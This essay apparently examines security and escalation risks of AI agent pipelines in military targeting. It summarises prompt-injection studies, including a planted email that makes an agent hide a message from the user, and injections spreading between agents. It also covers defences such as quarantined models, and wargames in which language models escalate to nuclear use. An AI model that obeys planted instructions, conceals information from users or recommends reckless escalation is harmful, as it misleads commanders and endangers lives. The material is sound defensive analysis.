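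This attack needs only a plausible false statement, which the agents pass on by doing their jobs correctly. An injected instruction would have to override what the user asked for, and to affect step 11 directly it would also have to survive several rounds of summary and then work on another agent. Human staffs also fall for planted reports, but intelligence analysts traditionally grade each source for reliability and pass the grade on with the report. A pipeline loses that protection if its summaries leave out where each statement came from.

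### How often attacks succeed

The evidence on how often attacks succeed comes from civilian agents, and the rate varies widely with the attacker's effort. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts, or about 3%, succeeded. But when the researchers ran a selected set of the attacks, most models broke nearly all of the rules at least once within ten tries.

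A later competition, run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the British and US governments' AI institutes, focused on injection through outside data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave no hint of it. For example, one planted email told an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user saw an ordinary list of emails. A watch officer could likewise receive an assessment that looks complete but omits a report.

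The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for a single exchange, not as a forecast of real attacks.

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports results from a fixed benchmark built from attacks in such competitions. An attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 24% to 53% against most models from other developers. But fixed benchmarks contain only attacks that somebody has already found. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and tested Fable 5.1 on the same 40, and 56.87% of attempts succeeded. Detectors that inspect incoming data for planted instructions reduced the rate to 12.80%.

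Anthropic considers this second test much harsher than real conditions, since attackers rarely know the target system in advance or get 200 tries at each task. This reasoning is fair for ordinary criminals, but a foreign intelligence service has more time and money, and if a military pipeline uses a commercial model, it may be able to practise on the same model.

### Whether attacks spread between agents

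In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a pipeline of six agents that analysed companies' financial filings. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each. They ran the attacks first with only written warnings in the agents' instructions, and then with four defences in the surrounding software. They counted an attack as successful if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

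| Where the attack entered | Written warnings only | All four defences |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 19% | 3.8% |
| Data returned by tools | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 3.4% |

Attacks succeeded most often through data from tools, but those through messages from other agents also worked almost a third of the time. These rates are high for 2026 because Paul and Nandy used three older models and reported whichever did worst. They put the overall success rate at 31.2% before the defences and 4.2% after, but the second figure would be 3.2% if the rates in the table were weighted the same way as for the first.

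The four defences were digital signatures on messages, filters between agents, restrictions on each agent's tools, and an alarm for unusual traffic. The signatures seem to explain most of the improvement in messages between agents, since on their own they cut the rate from 31% to 2.8%. But a signature only proves who sent a message. If the agent at step 5 relies on the false shipping notice, it will still sign its summary. The signature would stop an outsider from forging a message from step 5, but it would not stop this deception unless the record attached to the message also showed the public website as its source.

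Results from other experiments vary on how easily attacks spread. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), attempts to extract a secret from a group chat of agents mostly failed. One agent revealed the secret, but the two others did not repeat it. In a separate test with an orchestrator, a prompt failed in all five trials when sent once, but worked in three of five when repeated up to 15 times. These samples are very small. *AgentWorm* (2026) examined instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next and reported an overall success rate of 40% against the most resistant of five models.

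The tests used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so their results do not give a typical rate of spread. They do show that an agent sometimes stops an attack that has already taken over its neighbour. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* found that orchestrating several agents increased the risk from planted documents and even reversed some of the safety patterns seen in single agents, so testing agents one at a time may not predict how they behave together. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that research on defending groups of agents is much less mature than research on defending single models.

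### Why counting steps misleads

The objection to long pipelines is that every step gives an attacker another way in. By the product rule, an attack with a 1% chance of breaching each of 20 steps has about an 18% chance of breaching at least one. This calculation holds only if the attacker tries every step once and the steps are equally weak and fail independently.

An attacker has no direct way into many of the steps. In the naval pipeline, steps 2 to 5 take in data from outside, while most later steps read only what earlier agents have written or what the headquarters already holds. With four entry points, each with a 1% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach falls to about 4%. The later steps can still pass on an attack that began earlier.

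Attackers also look for the weakest point. If planted notices fool step 5 in 30% of cases, the attacker has at least a 30% chance of getting in, however many steps the chain has. The attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, although repeated failures might alert the defenders.

A safety measure can also create a weak point. In Anthropic's harsher coding test, filters meant to prevent misuse diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

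Breaches are not independent either, because steps often share a model. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that, with small changes, worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. If all 20 steps always failed together, the chance of any breach would be only 1%, but a breach would open the whole pipeline. Using a different model for each step limits this danger but gives the attacker more models to choose from, including the weakest. A mix of models protects best when several of them must agree before the pipeline continues.

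Assessing each outside input separately is more useful. Let pᵢ be the chance that an attack through input i succeeds, and hᵢ the harm that the attacker can then do. The harm depends on what the breached agent can do and on what later agents do because they rely on it. A capable attacker will choose the input with the largest pᵢ × hᵢ. Adding a step that reads only internal text and has no tools usually leaves that maximum unchanged. But if the headquarters lets step 20 transmit orders instead of placing them in a queue, hᵢ rises for every input that can influence an order, even though the number of steps stays the same.

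A pipeline's exposure to attack grows with its untrusted inputs and permissions, not with the number of steps as such. Adding steps still often increases exposure, because designers often add them to read another source or use another tool.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

If a model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data, engineers can separate them outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in the software around it. One such design divides the work between two models. A planning model reads the user's request and can use tools but never reads outside documents directly. A quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools and can return only values such as a name or a date.

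*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that adds a further check to this design. The planning model writes the plan in advance, and a conventional program carries it out, tracks where each value came from and applies security rules before every tool call. In the strait, the planning model would fix the sequence of steps before any agent opened the shipping notice. A hidden instruction in the notice could make the quarantined model return a wrong value, but it could not add a step to the plan.

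Such protection can make agents less useful, and sources disagree about how much. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, with comparable performance on the tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's security rules halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their system did about as well on those tasks as CaMeL without the rules, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. They also give a computer-checked proof that its method of tracking data is sound.

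Papers on other defences report smaller losses. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that limits what agents can delegate to one another, which reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers simulated the human approvals that some actions required, so this figure excludes the delays and mistakes of real approvers. *ATrust* (2026) widens the range of data an agent may trust as its task proceeds. With an older, small model, it cut the success rate of attacks from 50.19% to 3.61% and reduced usefulness by 1.67% when there was no attack. Under attack, though, the agent completed only 46.20% of its tasks.

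Intelligence work is a hard case for all these methods. Separation prevents the pipeline from following instructions in a document, but the document's contents can still be false. The false notice about the fishing boat would pass through the quarantined model as a properly formatted value. The software could label that value as untrusted, and the label would follow it into the track, the assessment and the draft order. But most of what an intelligence pipeline reads comes from outside, so a strict rule against acting on untrusted data would block almost every order.

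Somebody therefore has to decide when a report is good enough to act on. Garby and colleagues include an explicit command for this. It upgrades a value's label, and reviewers can find and examine it later. The headquarters still needs a sound reason for the decision, such as confirmation from a second sensor that the adversary does not control.

### What six cyber agencies advise

The six agencies behind *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* do not expect technical defences to remove these risks soon. They come from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which contributed two. One of the US agencies, the NSA (2026), announced the guidance on April 30. It sorts the risks into five groups:

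- Privilege risks arise when agents have more access than their tasks require, which increases the damage from a single compromise.
- Design and configuration risks include unvetted outside components and permissions that the system checks only once, at start-up.
- Behaviour risks include agents that pursue a goal in harmful ways, deceive their users or follow an attacker's instructions.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside data.
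- Accountability risks arise because long chains of decisions and fragmented records make it hard to establish what caused an outcome.

To illustrate structural risk, the agencies describe a hypothetical system whose agents plan, retrieve information and act. A small flaw in the orchestration makes the agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of computing resources. Some agents fail and hallucinate, and later agents accept the results as true. One agent then selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. The compromised agent spreads false information and gains access to sensitive data. The scenario shows how an ordinary fault can make an attack easier. A defender who investigates errors and attacks separately could miss the connection.

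The agencies' most restrictive advice is for organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An agent that fills in travel forms might qualify, depending on the data it handles, but Agent Network would not, because its uses include targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that the commercial models in decision support systems already in use may not have had enough security testing.

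The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, whereas the Department of War, in its January strategy, treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. The NSA, which is part of that department, urges defence organisations in its announcement to adopt the guidance's protective measures, but it does not repeat the advice about low-risk tasks.

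The guidance is not binding, and it is not entirely consistent. It acknowledges that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in defence. It also recommends that high-stakes actions require both agreement among several agents and a human's approval, which would serve little purpose if agents did only low-risk work. Read as a whole, the guidance supports starting with low-risk tasks and expanding as the evidence improves. The Pentagon has made targeting one of its first uses of agents, although even this reading would place it among the last to adopt.

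These agencies' advice is relevant to armed forces that run a pipeline on a closed, classified network, even if the agencies write mainly for organisations connected to the internet. Isolation makes it harder to tamper with tools or send stolen data out. But an intelligence pipeline exists to learn about an adversary, so it must still take in radio traffic, images and notices that the adversary can shape.

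## How a pipeline could escalate a conflict by accident

A pipeline's wrong output becomes far more serious if it leads armed forces to threaten or attack someone. This can escalate a conflict, increasing its intensity or scope, even if nobody wants a wider war. The evidence on whether agent pipelines make escalation more likely comes from history, simulated crises and reasoning about how pipelines work.

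### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Strategists classify escalation by what the people in charge intended. Accidental escalation results from an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised act. In August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake, and Britain raided Berlin the following night. Inadvertent escalation results from an intended act whose provocative effect its planners did not expect. When UN forces pushed into North Korea in 1950, their leaders dismissed the possibility that China would enter the war, but it did. Deliberate escalation is a knowing choice, such as Germany's decision to wage unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.

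A threat of retaliation may deter a government from escalating deliberately. It does little against inadvertent escalation, because leaders who do not realise they are escalating have no reason to hold back. They need to better understand how the other side will see their actions. Preventing accidents depends more on safe equipment and firm control over who can use it.

A pipeline can produce cases that are hard to classify. Suppose the vessel in the strait is a fishing boat, but the agent at step 8 records it as a missile boat, although no report mentions missiles. Step 9 then writes a track of a missile boat approaching the supply ship. The pipeline ranks a strike as the best option, the commander approves it, and the strike kills the crew. Their government considers this an unprovoked attack and sends warships.

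The best label for this is inadvertent escalation, because the commander meant to order the strike and had the authority to do so, but did not foresee that it would look like aggression. One could also call it accidental, since a malfunction produced the track and nobody meant to hit a fishing boat, or even deliberate, if the commander accepted that sinking a missile boat would widen the conflict. *Preventing The Unthinkable* (2022), a study of war between Russia and the West by the Dutch think tank HCSS, uses a broader category, "unintentional" escalation, which includes a Russian attack based on wrong intelligence.

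The escalation counts as inadvertent because a commander approved the strike. If step 20 had sent the same order straight to an armed drone, the escalation would have been accidental. The Department of War's assurance that commanders make every decision addresses accidental escalation but not inadvertent escalation, because a commander who sees only the false track can make the same mistake as the software. Preventing that mistake requires a way to discover that the track is wrong, as well as a rule that somebody must approve the strike.

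### A false picture presented as fact

The mistake at step 8 could reach the commander much as the false shipping notice did, with each later agent using the vessel's identity without checking it. It would also narrow the commander's choices. The agent at step 14 drafts options for dealing with an attack and may leave out "ask the vessel to identify itself", because the track already gives an identity. By step 16, the commander is choosing how to respond to an attack and is no longer prompted to consider whether there is one.

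Only some errors could escalate a conflict. If the pipeline mistakes a missile boat for a fishing boat, the headquarters may lose the supply ship, but it will not fire first. A pipeline's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk of escalation. Engineers can usually make a detector miss fewer threats by accepting more false alarms, so a pipeline that is better at protecting ships may also be more likely to start a fight. Evaluators would need to count missed threats and false alarms separately.

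### Less time for doubt

Suppose a suspected missile boat will be close enough to attack in 15 minutes, and a human staff needs 12 minutes to prepare options. During that time, the vessel may answer a radio call, or a patrol aircraft may get close enough to see fishing nets. The delay gives contrary evidence time to arrive, even though it was never meant as a safety measure.

A pipeline that produces options in ten seconds leaves the commander almost all of the 15 minutes. The commander can use that time to wait for better evidence, or can order the strike immediately. The choice depends on the commander's training and orders, and on the fear that the other side will shoot first. The Department of War's January strategy warns against slowness, which encourages the commander to strike sooner.

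Scholars worried about accidental escalation before language models became common. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, Johnson (2021) revisited Cold War thinking to ask whether AI would make it more likely. Johnson later argued that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on.

### Two pipelines reacting to each other

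The navy on the other side of the strait may also have a pipeline. Suppose the first headquarters, misled by its false track, moves a patrol boat closer as a precaution. The opposing pipeline classifies the move as preparation for an attack and recommends putting coastal missiles on alert. The first pipeline detects the alert and treats it as confirmation that the vessel was hostile. The original mistake has now led to a real alert that seems to confirm it, and neither side can easily tell that the other is reacting to that mistake.

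Whether such an exchange dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. Let g be the strength of each response relative to the move that prompted it. If the first move has size 1, the nth response has size gⁿ. When g is 0.5, the tenth response is about a thousandth of the size of the first move. When g is 1.2, it is about six times as large. Real military moves do not fit so neatly on one scale, but the calculation separates the strength of responses from their speed. Responding faster brings the tenth response sooner without changing g. If each side takes 20 minutes to respond, ten responses take more than three hours, which is enough time for senior officers to telephone each other. If each side takes 30 seconds, ten responses take five minutes.

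Neither side can inspect the other's software to find out what g is. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with nuclear inspections. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

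### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. An alarm reported an American missile launch, and four more reports followed. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight caused the false alarm. The sun, one of the satellites and a missile field in Montana had lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it resembled a missile's hot exhaust.

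The alarm came at a dangerous time. Documents from the National Security Archive (2018) show that the KGB's "main objective" since 1981 had been not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and that in 1983 senior Soviet figures feared a Western attack.

Petrov judged the alarm to be false because he reasoned that the United States would begin a nuclear war with a massive attack, not with five missiles. He drew on knowledge about how wars start that the satellite system lacked. His judgement also allowed time for ground radars to check the alarm. The satellites gave up to 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so the radars would have shown within about a quarter of an hour whether any missiles were on the way.

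Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they say that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. At least three levels of command stood between the satellite operators and a decision to act, and Soviet plans called for retaliating only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. In this respect, a longer chain was safer, because people at each level above Petrov could also stop a false alarm.

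People do not always use a pause well. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays at the US Strategic Air Command show 2 incoming missiles and then 200. About two minutes later, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, a step that is easy to reverse. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that the operators gave great weight to the faulty display even though they could also see satellite and radar data that showed no attack. It also suggests that an assessment written by AI could be harder to dismiss, because calling a higher headquarters would not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

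### What happens in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) put five language models in charge of invented nations and found that they tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and were sensitive to changes in the scenario.

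Later studies used newer models and more detailed designs. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed.

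At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Models seldom backed down when threatened. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. It occurred three times, twice by accident. Payne's rules gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three rungs more severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result. This rule turned two lesser choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. In one case, the model had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited". Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The two accidents show how a small malfunction can have an extreme result when a crisis is already near the top of the scale, but how often they happened depended on a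 probability that Payne set.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, which was a set number of turns after which a side that was behind would lose for good. The model had no less opportunity to reason on each turn in the games with a deadline, so the difference is not evidence about hurried decisions. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

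The results also depended on which models played each other. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations. An armed force that tests its pipeline against a copy of the same pipeline could therefore get a reassuring result that does not hold against an adversary's system.

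*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, asked models for advice instead of having them play a game. Benjamin Jensen, the advocate of agent staffs, produced it with colleagues from CSIS and Scale AI. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses.

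In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of responses. The share of responses that recommended either nuclear option, nearly always a threat, ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

The answers often changed when the researchers repeated a prompt. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who runs a pipeline once would see only one answer and not know that another run might give a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of its responses.

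Jensen and colleagues found that the models' nuclear recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. On average, models recommended nuclear options in 31% of responses when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In one test of wording, the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

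*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined conventional strikes. Each simulation had six invented nations, all run by the same model, in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On each turn, a nation chose three actions from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three older models and used past conflicts to estimate the civilian casualties from each type of strike. The last two columns of the table cover strikes on civilian targets and on "dual-use" targets, such as power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

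| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Estimated casualties per strike, turns 1–4 | Estimated casualties per strike, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions. If the nations used all of them, Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target about once in 73 actions and Gemini 2.5 about once in 280. These rates are low for a single choice, but they add up over a campaign. The estimated harm per strike also rose as the conflict continued. This does not show that longer pipelines cause more harm, because the turns were rounds of fighting between nations, not steps in one pipeline.

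### From simulations to headquarters

The models in these studies performed different tasks from those in the pipelines that armed forces are fielding. Payne and Drinkall had them act for whole nations, with nobody above them who could reject their decisions. The models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark only gave advice, which is closer to a staff's work, but on questions that a head of government would decide. An agent at step 11 has to interpret a turn by one vessel. None of the studies measured how often a model overstates that kind of threat, or whether an officer would notice the error.

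The design of the games may also have encouraged aggression. In Payne's simulation, the side that chose the more escalatory action on a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough of it won, so a model may have escalated simply because it was playing well. Half of the actions on Drinkall's list were strikes, and Drinkall accepts that this may have encouraged the models to choose them. A human player might also use a nuclear weapon in a game but never consider it in office. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another study of models in simulated conflict, warns that such agents are not human decision-makers and that their behaviour partly reflects how researchers instruct them.

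Few studies compare models with people. None of Payne, Drinkall, or Jensen and colleagues gave people the same task as the models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same reading material and choices as human players in simulated crises over Greenland, Taiwan and other issues, but the players were students, not officers. A model gives the same answer all five times on only 43% of prompts. It is hard to judge how alarming this is, because nobody knows how often five officers would agree, or how often one officer would give the same answer on five different days. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues call for experts to answer the same scenarios.

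The inconsistency between runs is the result most likely to carry over to a real headquarters, because it does not depend on the rules of a game or on what the right answer is. A rate such as nuclear use in 95% of games is much less informative about military use, because it comes from three models, no longer the newest, in 21 games that rewarded escalation.

### How a pipeline could slow escalation

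Leaders have also escalated because they knew too little or had too few choices. In 1914, the German army's mobilisation plan depended on sending troops into Belgium. The invasion brought Britain into the war, although keeping Britain out was a central aim of German diplomacy. If the army's staff could have worked out a second plan in an afternoon, the chancellor might have had an alternative. Supporters of agents make a similar case today. Drinkall quotes Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2023 that AI could "improve the quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions as well as their speed.

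In the strait, a pipeline could search old records in seconds and find that the same boat turns at the same point every night. It could also suggest three non-violent responses to a commander who had considered only shooting. Jensen and colleagues found slight evidence that models can act with restraint when they have more freedom. In a sample of scenarios, they let models reject the listed options and propose their own. Of the 12 proposals that departed from a model's usual answer, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force.

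The Soviet satellites were meant to put this idea into practice by doubling the warning time, so that leaders would have longer to think. They did provide more time, but also produced the false alarm. Similarly, a pipeline's extra information calms a crisis only if it is accurate, and its speed helps only if the commander uses the minutes it saves to check. None of the three recent simulations tested this, because none included a human commander who received the models' advice.

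### Whether steps, speed or authority matter most

The simulations did not vary the number of steps, so they cannot show directly whether longer pipelines escalate more. They do show that escalation does not require a long chain. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, a single question to one model was enough to produce a recommendation to make a nuclear threat.

The chance of a mistaken attack is the chance that a false threat reaches the point of decision, multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it there. For a rough calculation, suppose that each step has a 1% chance of an error, that errors are independent and uncorrected, and that a fixed share of the chains with errors produce a false threat. Lengthening the chain from 20 steps to 40 then makes a false threat 1.8 times as likely. If the commander would have stopped 90% of false strikes, letting the pipeline fire without approval makes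 a mistaken attack ten times as likely. But if the commander would have stopped only 20%, it makes a mistaken attack just 1.25 times as likely, and doubling the chain's length matters more.

Where human approval works, the risk therefore depends mainly on whether a pipeline has the authority to act without it. Speed affects whether approval works, because a rushed commander has less chance to find the mistake. Speed also leaves less time to interrupt an exchange between two opposing pipelines. The number of steps matters mostly because extra steps can make the picture more or less accurate. A two-step pipeline that can fire within seconds could easily be more dangerous than a 40-step one whose orders wait for an officer with the time and means to check whether the missile boat exists.

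## Who is accountable for what a pipeline does

Critics of long pipelines argue that when many agents contribute to a mistaken attack, nobody can say who is accountable for it. Armed forces faced this problem long before they had AI agents, and philosophers and lawyers have proposed several answers. Whether those answers work for a pipeline depends on the kind of responsibility involved.

### Accountability, traceability, liability and blame

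Accountability is the duty to answer for an act. People easily confuse it with traceability, legal liability and moral blame. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from records how an output came about. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay. Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly and has no good excuse.

Investigators can trace an error, and an institution can answer for it, without any individual being legally liable. In August 2021, a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Defense Department accepted responsibility and described its operations in less than a month, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). An Air Force inspector general traced the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. People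 still disagree about whether anyone was to blame.

Engineers can improve traceability by adding logs to a pipeline, but logs do not determine who is accountable for the actions they record. An organisation can assign accountability even without logs. A navy, for example, holds a captain accountable when a ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep and another officer was steering.

### The responsibility gap

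The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave in normal use, but a machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

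In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. He held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considered three candidates and rejected each. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commander did not make the choice and could not predict it. The machine cannot meaningfully be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

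A pipeline that needs a commander's approval does not fit Sparrow's case well, because a person makes the final choice. It fits Matthias's case only in part, because a language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it is in use, although its makers still cannot predict every answer.

Perhaps the best reply to both philosophers is that the commander who fields a system answers for it. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, 2015) proposes a version of this, in which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. On this view, unpredictability is no excuse, because the commander can foresee that the system will behave unpredictably, even without knowing what specific harm it will cause.

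The reply works better for accountability, which an armed force can assign by order, than for moral blame, which depends on what the commander could have known and done. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's January strategy requires adopting leading AI models within 30 days of their release. If a commander has to field a new model on that schedule, without test results or the right to refuse, most of the blame for a foreseeable failure belongs to whoever set the schedule.

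### Many hands and moral crumple zones

Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980) that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision, and blaming the whole organisation, which can let every individual escape blame. Thompson would instead ask what each person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them, though ignorance is a poor excuse for somebody who should have found out.

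A pipeline changes which people are involved more than it increases their number. If one team sets up all 20 steps of the naval pipeline with one company's model, it involves no more people than a two-step version would. It may involve fewer than a human staff, where a different analyst might have written each report. But some of the people who matter most, such as the supplier's engineers, work outside the chain of command. A commander can order an analyst to explain a report but usually has no such authority over the supplier's staff.

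Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares some human operators to the crumple zone that absorbs the force of a car crash. These operators take the blame when a system fails, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the aircraft. Accounts of the crash emphasised pilot error, although years of automation had given the pilots little practice at flying in such conditions. A watch officer who releases orders prepared by 20 agent steps is in a similar position.

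### What a commander must have known

Under the law of war doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes. Prosecutors generally have to prove that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, had the required knowledge of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Treaties differ on what a commander must have known to be held responsible for subordinates' crimes. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) covers commanders who knew of a crime or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening or about to happen. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2001 Čelebići appeal judgment that some such information must have been available to the commander. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers military commanders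 who "should have known", which lawyers often read as including a duty to find out. The United States has ratified neither treaty, but it accepts the general principle of command responsibility.

Command responsibility applies poorly to AI agents because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit one. A commander who approves a strike that an agent recommended is responsible for their own decision. Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

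Courts judge such decisions by what the commander could reasonably have known at the time. A US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the destruction of much of northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed it was militarily necessary. For most war crimes involving attacks on civilians, prosecutors must also prove intent, although some tribunals have accepted recklessness. An honest mistake is therefore rarely a war crime, whether an analyst or an AI agent caused it.

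A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty, but victims may find this hard to enforce. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it was descending. The United States later agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims against the government and companies that helped build Aegis, because US law bars such suits over combat. The supplier of a military pipeline might have similar protection.

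### An invented gun and a signature

Suppose the vessel in the strait is a fishing boat. The agent at step 4 describes a satellite image and reports a deck gun that is not there. Later agents accept the report, and the agent at step 12 concludes that the vessel is preparing to attack. After step 16, the commander chooses an armed interception. The watch officer signs the order after step 20, and a patrol boat opens fire and kills three fishermen.

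The watch officer signed the order but may have had little control over it. If the screen showed only "armed vessel, hostile intent" and the officer had a minute to decide, the officer had no practical way to discover the fabrication. The officer is more responsible if the image was one click away and the rules required someone to open it. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, so whoever designed the approval screen shares responsibility for how the officer used it.

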